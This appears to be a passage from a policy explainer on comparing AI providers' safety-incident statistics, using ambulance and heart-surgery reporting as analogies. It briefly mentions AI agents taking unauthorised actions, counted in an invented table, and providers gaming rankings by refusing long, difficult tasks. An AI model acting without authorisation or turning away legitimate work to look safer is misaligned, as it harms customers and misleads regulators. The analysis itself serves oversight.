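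Stelling and colleagues rated twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, and seven scored zero for internal audit. The compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would be a good time to check that the numbers are still accurate.

### Comparing two providers

Two providers' figures are comparable only if both use the same definitions and measure of exposure, wait the same length of time for late reports, and correct for what their monitoring misses. The British ambulance services are an example of how to test this. Auditors analysed 471,000 emergency calls in Wales and calculated that England's rules would have put only 0.6% more calls in the most urgent category, according to Bevan and Hamblin. They concluded that comparing the two countries was fair. Comparing services within England was riskier, because the share of calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

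Different providers may also get different work from their customers. This table compares unauthorised actions per million tasks at the invented provider and at an invented rival.

| | Invented provider | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 80 | 70 |
| Long tasks | 480 | 420 |
| Share of tasks that are long | 5% | 15% |
| All tasks | 100 | 122.5 |
| All tasks, if 5% were long | 100 | 87.5 |

The rival is safer on both short and long tasks but looks worse overall because it does more long ones. Calculating both rates for the same mix of tasks corrects this. A regulator could publish a standard mix, but would have to update it as customers' habits changed.

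Publishing comparable figures can do a lot of good. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin. Some had their results published, some received them privately and some received nothing. The hospitals with published results made significantly greater efforts to improve. Patients did not switch to better hospitals, but managers cared about their hospital's reputation, as AI providers care about theirs.

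A league table is harmful when it ranks differences that are mostly chance. Suppose ten providers of the same size all have a true average of 96 serious incidents a year. In a typical year, the best would record about 81 and the worst about 111, so a regulator that published the table would shame a company that was exactly as safe as the one ranked first. New York State's reports on heart surgery avoid this by identifying hospitals with statistically unusual death rates instead of ranking them all. In the example, a regulator that named only providers with more than 125 incidents would name one unfairly about once in 50 years.

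Even good statistics leave an incentive to avoid difficult work. Death rates after heart surgery in New York fell quickly, but researchers found that mandatory reporting of such rates encourages hospitals to turn away the sickest patients. An AI provider could improve its ranking by refusing long tasks, which its customers might then give to a less careful competitor. Adjusting for the mix of tasks reduces that incentive. Regulators should keep voluntary reports out of any ranking, because the company whose employees are most willing to report problems could come last.
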